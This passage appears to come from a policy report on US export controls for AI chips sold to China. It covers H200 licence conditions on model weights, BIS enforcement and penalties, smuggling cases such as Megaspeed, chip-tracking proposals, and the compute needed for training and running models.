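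The licence names the operator as the ultimate consignee, and BIS can address conditions to it directly. If it does, the exporter must send the operator those conditions in writing, and breaking them violates the EAR. But the undertakings may appear only in the exporter's certification and not in the licence, in which case the operator has made them only to the exporter. Export licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a licence includes the undertakings.

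The exporter commits itself directly to BIS by making the certification. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty for a false statement without proving that the exporter knew it was false, although a company that checked carefully can expect a lower penalty. Part 764 also treats statements to BIS as continuing, so the exporter must report a material change once it has information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to it. This general duty fills part of the gap in clause (vi), which does not itself require an updated list of remote users.

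However, an exporter cannot report a breach it has not heard about. The EAR normally let exporters rely on a customer's statements if there are no red flags. The H200 certification is stricter because the exporter must verify the undertakings, but the exporter may do so by asking the operator.

| Company | To whom is it committed? | What can BIS do after a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant in Shenzhen | The operator, if the rental contract covers the point | Put it on the Entity List, or penalise it if it lied for the application or helped someone else break a licence |
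| The operator in Shanghai | The exporter, and BIS if the licence has conditions addressed to the operator | Refuse it more chips, put it on the Entity List, or penalise it for breaking a condition |
| The exporter | BIS | Fine it, revoke its licence, bar it from exporting, or refer it for prosecution |
| The company that buys the weights | Nobody, unless BIS authorised the sale on terms | Put it on the Entity List |

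### The penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of twice the value of the transaction and a fixed sum, which the Commerce Department raised to $374,474 in January 2025.

For large shipments, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which had exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes this as the statutory maximum, so the exports must have been worth about $126 million.

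When the breach is a transfer of weights, it is less clear which transaction determines the maximum penalty. If BIS penalised the exporter for a false certification about 1,000 H200s at roughly $30,000 each, the transaction would be worth $30 million and the maximum would be $60 million. If BIS penalised the transfer itself, and the tenant had given the weights away, the maximum would be $374,474.

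Besides imposing fines, BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, though this achieves little once the chips have arrived. It can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR. In fiscal 2025 it issued 29 of these orders against people and companies with criminal convictions. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company to the Entity List without a conviction if it decides that the risk is high enough.

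General Prohibition 10 of the EAR is the most useful provision for chips already in Shanghai. It forbids anyone to use, service, store or finance an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If Nvidia learned that the operator had broken a condition of its licence, it could not repair the H200s or supply spare parts without BIS's permission. The operator would lose the chips only gradually, as they failed.

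### Enforcing a promise inside China

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment would mostly limit where the Shenzhen company's managers could travel. Collecting a fine would be difficult unless the company had money or business outside China. The evidence is also in China, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. An operator that opened its customer records to BIS might therefore break Chinese law, and one that wanted to conceal a violation could cite this as a legitimate reason to refuse.

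American courts have jurisdiction over a US exporter, but liability often depends on proof of what the exporter knew. Prosecutors must show that a violation was wilful, and section 744.24, on large rentals abroad, applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the planned use. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, but a record of plausible answers from the operator is good evidence that the exporter acted honestly. The government also generally has only five years to start a case, whereas the undertaking on weights has no end date. Even a successful case would not undo a transfer of weights, because a court can order someone to hand over a smuggled server but can't be sure of getting every copy of a file.

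BIS can put pressure on some Chinese companies without going to court, by refusing them more chips. ByteDance reportedly received about 10,000 H200s out of an allowance of 100,000. The other 90,000 would cost around $2.7 billion, and ByteDance would be foolish to risk losing them by making an unauthorised transfer to one customer.

This works best on a large buyer that expects to order again. A small tenant may never have bought a chip from an American company, and can move to another operator or to Huawei processors. The buyer must also believe that it will get more chips if it complies. That is doubtful at the moment, because the Chinese government limits imports and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

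BIS must also be willing to cut companies off. It put 142 entities on the Entity List in 2025, but added none between October and mid-2026, according to a news report carried by MEXC. One source told the reporters that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Large buyers may reasonably conclude that a trade truce protects them.

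A listing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can have severe consequences, and it does much more damage now than it did a few years ago. The legal restriction is the same, but BIS now grants far fewer licences for listed companies. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, for unusual situations such as winding down a business.

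### The enforcement record

BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162.

Of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, $95 million came from a settlement with Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software. The other 52 civil cases averaged only about $250,000 each. The criminal statistics also cover much more than chips. The 65 convictions that year include cases of smuggling guns to Mexico, exporting stolen vehicles, and distributing heroin and fentanyl. One defendant was sentenced to 16 years for a scheme involving aircraft, cocaine and money laundering.

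Cadence had exported software and hardware to organisations on the Entity List that BIS considers critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation. The company also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge. Some employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew that one customer's name was an alias for a military university on the list. A cloud provider's identity checks are meant to catch this kind of deception, but the authorities could prove it in this case because an American company had kept the emails and sales records.

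In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case over AI chips themselves. The Justice Department made the case public that December. Hsu and the company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China.

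The charges in the largest case have not been proven. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. According to the Department of Justice (2026), this is one of six investigations since January 2025 into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, with 17 defendants in all.

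Prosecutors elsewhere have used other laws. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2025), the government said the servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but it did not know where they ended up. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek. A fraud charge can rest on a lie to the supplier, so the prosecutors did not have to show that a chip reached China or that anyone broke American law.

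### How many chips go astray?

These cases include only the smuggling that somebody discovered. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had no direct count and worked from press reports and other indirect evidence.

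Court cases give a more solid figure for a smaller part of the trade. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would pay for about 62,500 chips. This estimate assumes that the price is right and the charges are true, and it leaves out smugglers who have not been caught.

Journalists and analysts have also compared customs records with the chips they can find in data centres. Chips that appear in the records but can't be found may have gone to China, or they may be in a warehouse or a building the analysts don't know about. The best-known comparison concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that rents chips to Chinese customers.

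### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Most came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for helping the Chinese military.

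Later figures are higher. Crypto News Navigator cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showing that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, by November 2025. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line, which is faster than the H200 and which President Trump has said he will not approve for China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The three sums need not conflict, since they cover early purchases, recorded imports and total deals.

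Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed, which had data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, and that US rules then allowed such rentals outside China. The suspicion that Megaspeed broke the law therefore rests mainly on a separate claim that some chips were physically moved to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes both remote use by Chinese companies and re-export to China as allegations. The main public evidence of missing chips is the customs records, which reportedly show that the company imported more chips than it has installed. The 136,000 figure is the number of chips imported, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many are missing.

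The official investigation began in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

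Accounts of that handover conflict. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, saying that senior department officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had neither told the investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, that prosecutors asked for the pause. Agencies often stop inquiries to avoid interfering with a criminal case, so the pause alone does not show favouritism.

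Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with the US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. The census could settle whether chips are missing if the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations. However, Megaspeed is paying for it, and a count in late 2026 may not show where the chips were in 2024.

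On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. Reuters identified one of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights.

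Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang but released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution" (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

By early December 2026, US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed and had not said how many chips, if any, reached China. The facts they had publicly established explain why they investigated the company and consider it a risk, but do not show that it smuggled anything.

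The listing is a severe commercial sanction, but it does not remove the chips the company already has. It may also have weakened section 744.24, under which existing operators risk future export restrictions if they keep large Chinese tenants without a licence. Megaspeed already faces such restrictions, so that risk gives it little reason to drop its Chinese customers.

Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS also had to name each of the seven companies separately. A new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be listed automatically, though suppliers would have good reason to be suspicious of it.

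### Were the earlier deployments legal?

Megaspeed was one of many companies renting chips to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. In the November rule on remote access, BIS also commented on the legality of data centres that were already doing this. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". If a $1 billion shipment to a data centre in Johor needed a licence and had none, the maximum civil penalty would be $2 billion. General Prohibition 10 could also bar anyone who knew of the violation from servicing the chips.

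The legal argument differs for sales and rentals, and is clearer for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. BIS told exporters in May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement for such sales had applied all along. Exporters could easily have concluded otherwise, because BIS had moved the requirement for the fastest chips into the AI Diffusion Rule and then, in May 2025, declined to enforce that rule.

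Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that the move also made the requirement stricter. The 2023 version applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. The version BIS now applies to the fastest chips has no knowledge test, so an exporter can be liable even if a shell company deceived it. FDD (2026), a policy brief critical of the Commerce Department's record, takes the guidance to suggest that American firms had illegally sold chips to Chinese companies.

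The exporters have a good answer, at least for sales between May 2025 and May 2026. The government had publicly said it would not enforce the provision containing the requirement, and courts can reject a penalty if a company had no fair warning of what the law required. BIS would reply that it had suspended only the new worldwide controls and never said that sales to Chinese companies were unrestricted. Both readings were plausible at the time, so large penalties for that year are hard to justify unless an exporter hid what it was doing.

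Rentals are harder for BIS to challenge. BIS could argue that chips in a Malaysian company's data centre were "for" Alibaba if the Malaysian company ordered them to fulfil a contract with Alibaba. That argument would be hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing position on cloud services. It would also mean that section 744.24 was largely unnecessary, because chips for large rentals would already have needed licences.

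A particular deployment could still be illegal, for example if a nominally Malaysian operator belonged to a Chinese parent or had physically handed over the servers. But an honest operator that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese tenant in 2024 has a strong defence.

BIS's May 2026 assurance to "bona fide" operators protects the continued running of the data centre but not the company that sold it the chips, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. The 90-day period in the November rule concerns permission to continue and offers no amnesty for past conduct.

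### BIS's capacity

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the number of transactions it oversees. It had 500 to 600 staff before its current expansion, and Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but does not say how many people it has hired.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence or the goods left, and the rest took place after delivery. BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it made about one early check for every 565. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the work. With around a dozen such officers, each would have completed roughly 135 checks, or more than two a week.

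More staff would help BIS count chips in Johor and compare customer lists with company registers. BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, but these methods mostly suit physical goods. A trained model doesn't pass through customs, and an extra inspector in Singapore can't visit a data centre in Shanghai without China's cooperation.

By early December 2026, US authorities had announced no case over transferring weights or giving access to a trained model in breach of chip licence conditions. The 17 people in the Justice Department's count face charges over smuggled semiconductors, and BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091. The H200 conditions are also new, and Chinese companies received their first sizeable deliveries only in the summer. Investigators normally need more than a few months to build a case. Private transfers may also have happened unnoticed.

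The first case will probably concern published weights, because BIS can download them itself. It would still have to link the model to licensed chips. If it did, the American exporter would be the easiest company to take to court, even if it had not known about the model.

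## How do these conditions fit with other controls on computing power?

Licence conditions are one form of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to regulate than the data, algorithms and people that also go into a model. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them, and officials can count them and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors.

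A government can use these properties to see who is developing AI (visibility), influence who gets the means to do so (allocation) and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement). Sastry and colleagues note that the three overlap, since withholding chips from a rule-breaker also enforces the rule. With a licence condition, BIS likewise uses the prospect of future chips to enforce a promise about models.

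### What changes when chips become a service, and then a model

Sastry and colleagues rate chips high on all four properties and trained models low on two of them. They do not rate rented computing separately, so the middle column gives a rough rating based on the same properties.

| | Chips | Rented computing | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect? | High | High for the operator, low for everyone else | Low |
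| Easy to withhold? | High | High until the rental ends | Medium |
| Easy to measure? | High | High, from the operator's bills | Low |
| Few suppliers? | High | Medium, because of small operators and resellers | High |

Rented computing keeps most of the advantages of hardware as a point of control, but the operator holds them instead of the exporting government. BIS can benefit only if the operator answers its questions.

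The "medium" rating for withholding a trained model makes sense for closed models, whose developers can refuse customers. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The administration could not have restricted access to a model whose weights were already on the internet. The "high" rating for suppliers reflects how few organisations could train a leading model in early 2024, but having few developers does not limit how many copies of a model can be made.

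Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before or during training, because copies of a finished model are hard to find. BIS requires the H200 certification early, when it decides on the chips, but clause (vii) is meant to control the model at a later stage, when control over hardware helps BIS least.

### Six ways to control the same chips

| Control | What it can stop | What it needs | What it leaves open |
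|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on later use | Breaches by buyers that want more chips | Truthful answers, inspections and future sales to withhold | Private copies of weights |
| Refusing the chips | Legal supply | Customs enforcement and no equal alternative | Smuggling, rental and Chinese chips |
| Capping quantities | A very large build-up | Accurate sales figures | Any use of the chips below the cap |
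| Verifying location | Secret moves to another country | A mechanism that resists tampering | Remote use and the finished model |
| Limits built into chips | Some large training runs, even by a dishonest owner | New, secure hardware | Older chips, smaller runs and finished models |
| Renting from data centres under US control | Diversion, and further use after a cut-off | An operator that checks its customers | Weights that a tenant has downloaded |

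### Refusals and caps

Refusing to export the chips requires no promises from the buyer and no later checks on who trained which models with them.

Congress may soon require BIS to refuse export licences for the fastest chips. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes several measures on chips. The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The ban comes from one of those measures, the AI Overwatch Act, and covers chips of Blackwell's class, which are one generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS could therefore presumably keep licensing H200s, and clause (vii) would still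 apply to them.

A ban's effect depends on how well it is enforced. Nanos and colleagues estimate, partly from private sources, that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H200s. No licence condition applies to smuggled chips, so a ban that mainly replaced licensed sales with smuggling would leave BIS knowing less than before.

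A cap allows sales but limits the total computing power sold. The January 2026 rule caps H200 sales to China at half the volume that US customers have received. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that the comparison covers all US sales of the same chip since its launch. The cap therefore rises as US customers buy more H200s.

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), calculated that China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s under the cap, more than twice the expected output of Chinese chip factories that year. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would perform

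900,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second,

and would need little more than three days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold of the former control on weights. No developer could link them all for a single training run, but the figure shows how generous the cap is.

The cap has one advantage over most of the other conditions, in that BIS can check it from the exporter's sales figures without relying on a Chinese company's word. The cap has made no difference so far, because China's import limits have kept sales far below it, at roughly 80,000 chips in the quarter to October 2026.

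### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" to detect diversion. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, these mechanisms could include export certificates, software-based authentication and regular check-ins with a server.

The most demanding option is a "ping". A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about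 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could only slow the answer, so to fake the chip's location he would have to extract its secret key and put it on another device in Johor.

Nvidia's position on whether chip tracking can work is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

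The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Any additional way of communicating with a chip does give attackers another target, though a function that only signs a number is less dangerous than one that can switch the chip off. Suspicion may also deter buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied having built any.

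The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips were. That argument is plausible for Malaysia, where the main fear is that chips will move on to China. Location checks would help much less with H200s licensed for Shanghai, because they would show only that the chips were still in Shanghai.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, examines the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism of its choice. "Periodic" inspections would count, even if the operator knew the date in advance and could prepare. So would company attestations, which would only add another promise to those in the H200 certification. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and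 up to two more to require them, so they might not be required until about four years after the act became law.

The committee nevertheless advanced the bill, a week after Super Micro's co-founder was indicted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the measures in the defence bill and says Congress was on course to pass them within days. The House had not voted by 8 December, and Congress could still change the text.

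### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also restrict what its owner does with it. Sastry and colleagues discuss several designs:

- A limit on networking would let a chip exchange data quickly with only a fixed number of others. Large training runs depend on fast connections among thousands of chips, so the owner could not easily combine them.
- Remote enforcement would let an outside party disable or slow down chips that someone was using in breach of the rules.
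- Multiparty control would make several parties approve a risky training run before the chips could carry it out.

Unlike clause (vii), such a limit would not depend on an operator's honesty. It would need hardware that resists tampering by an owner with physical possession and plenty of time, and the H200s already in China would not have that protection. Sastry and colleagues say that some ideas for governing computing power still need fundamental research, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. Whoever controlled a remote off-switch would also have a great deal of power over other countries' data centres.

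Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier, cruder US export limits. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 is only 15 per cent of the H200's, but it exchanges data with its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200. It is therefore slow at training but still quite good at inference, where memory speed often determines how fast a chip can write out a model's answers.

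None of these designs gives BIS control of the weights after training. A networking limit might prevent a large model from being trained in Shanghai, but the limited chips can still run one trained elsewhere.

### Keeping the chips and renting them out

A government that wants to sell computing power without losing control of the hardware can keep the chips in data centres under its own jurisdiction, or with companies it can easily punish. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report large training runs, which would give the government information that providers already have about their customers.

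According to McGuire, the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This could extend BIS's authority, especially if it covered chips in the United States, because the November 2026 rule requires licences only for chips abroad. If it did, BIS could license a rental in Texas on condition that the tenant did not download the weights.

Such a condition would be easier to enforce than clause (vii), because the operator would be an American company and could design the service so that the tenant could use its finished model only through a limited connection. But the tenant would have to leave its most valuable product in an American data centre, and a Chinese developer with any alternative would probably refuse.

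### The dispute over strategy

The US government has been inconsistent about what it wants from these controls. It reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026 while Congress was working on limits to cloud access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that these moves together "sent mixed signals". People disagree about the conditions partly because they disagree about the aims, since keeping chips from the Chinese army, slowing Chinese AI companies and protecting Nvidia's market call for different policies.

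Supporters of conditional sales hope to prevent military use of the chips while keeping the commercial market. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, quotes Nvidia calling the January rule "a thoughtful balance that is great for America". ITIF (2025), a think tank that favours technology exports, argues that China would rather its companies bought domestic chips, so the earlier ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". It adds that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip.

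The rule led to some sales, but there is no comparable evidence that it denied anything to the military. US authorities have published no checks that would have found a breach, and clause (vii) does not cover a laboratory without a cloud business. The claim that conditions can separate civilian from military use remains unproven, at least for trained models.

Critics who want tighter controls say the promises are worth little. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable", and CNAS calls its safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The Carnegie Endowment quotes Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, who warned that exporting the hardware would be "possibly decisive in the AI race". Many members of Congress from both parties agree. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes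 Senate Democrats pressing President Trump on China policy in September, and Republicans lead the chip bills.

They are mostly right about enforcement, since BIS has no reliable way to detect a private transfer of weights. But "worthless" overstates the problem, because a large buyer that still wants more chips has a reason to avoid an open breach, and the quantity cap does not depend on promises from anyone in China. Doshi's warning is hard to test because only 80,000 chips arrived. Sales near the cap would have tested it much better.

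Other critics say the controls drive customers away. In May 2025, after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, ITIF (2025) argued that such controls push American firms out of the market and create openings for Chinese competitors. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from that restriction. Beijing also objects to the three chip bills, which it denounced in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

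The H20 case shows that refusing exports of a chip reduces sales, but it provides little evidence about the effect of conditions. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) puts reported orders from Chinese companies at more than two million H200s by February 2026. Even if that is too high, it suggests that the KYC terms and the undertakings on weights did not deter many buyers. The Chinese government then held back the imports. ITIF's own argument that Beijing favours domestic chips also suggests that the conditions had little effect on sales, because Beijing would presumably have that preference whether or not American chips came with conditions.

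The claim that buyers will turn to foreign clouds has better support, but this shift began well before the H200 conditions existed. Chinese companies went to data centres in Southeast Asia because they were refused the chips, and the November rule may now lead them to move some of their training back to China.

Egan and Heim make a sound argument for rental, that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but the US government made little use of this advantage. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out which Chinese AI companies were legally renting Nvidia chips overseas, and how. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

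### Open models and cheaper training

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models. A military institute that can download one of these has less need for a model trained on licensed H200s, and the company that published it has no record of who has a copy. Clause (vii) can therefore deny a restricted party only the advantage that models trained on licensed chips have over the best model available for download. If that advantage is a few months of progress, that is all the time the United States gains, even with perfect enforcement.

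The clause probably forbids cloud companies from publishing models trained on licensed H200s, so in principle it could make open models scarcer. But Alibaba can use other chips to train the models it wants to publish and keep the H200s for its closed ones.

The amount of computing needed for a given ability is also falling. Better algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues explain, improve models without a larger investment. DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of the speed. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was at least as capable as the original version, but took only about a sixth of the estimated number of operations. A sixth is 2.6 halvings (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6), which gives

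21 months ÷ 2.6 ≈ 8 months per halving.

This comparison covers only two models, and the figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, it shows how quickly a fixed limit can lose its effect. The 757 H200s that an operator abroad can rent to Chinese companies without a licence would take more than two years to complete GPT-4's training run and about four months to complete V3's. If the requirement kept halving every eight months, then two years after V3 they would need only about 16 days.

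Better algorithms help a company with 100,000 chips as well as one with 757, so the company with more chips can still train the better model. Hardware controls can therefore preserve a lead for some time after they stop preventing rivals from developing a particular ability. This is of some use for staying ahead of Chinese companies, but much less for keeping a certain military tool from an army.

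### Running models still takes chips

Computing power still matters when training gets cheaper, because people also have to run the models. Sastry and colleagues note that running a model for all its users generally takes many times as much computing as training it, even though a single user needs very little. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses AI even after the exporting country has lost control of the weights.

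DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the combined memory of a single server with eight H200s (8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes). A military research team could run its own copy on that server, and export controls are unlikely to keep eight chips out of a country the size of China.

Now suppose a security service wants the same model to read 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the service needs

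10⁹ × 10,000 × 2 × 37 × 10⁹ = 7.4 × 10²³ operations a day.

An H200 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the job would take nearly 22,000 H200s running continuously. That is more than twice as many as ByteDance reportedly received in the summer of 2026. Smaller models would need fewer chips, and Chinese chips could do some or all of the work, but the service would still have to find and power thousands of chips.
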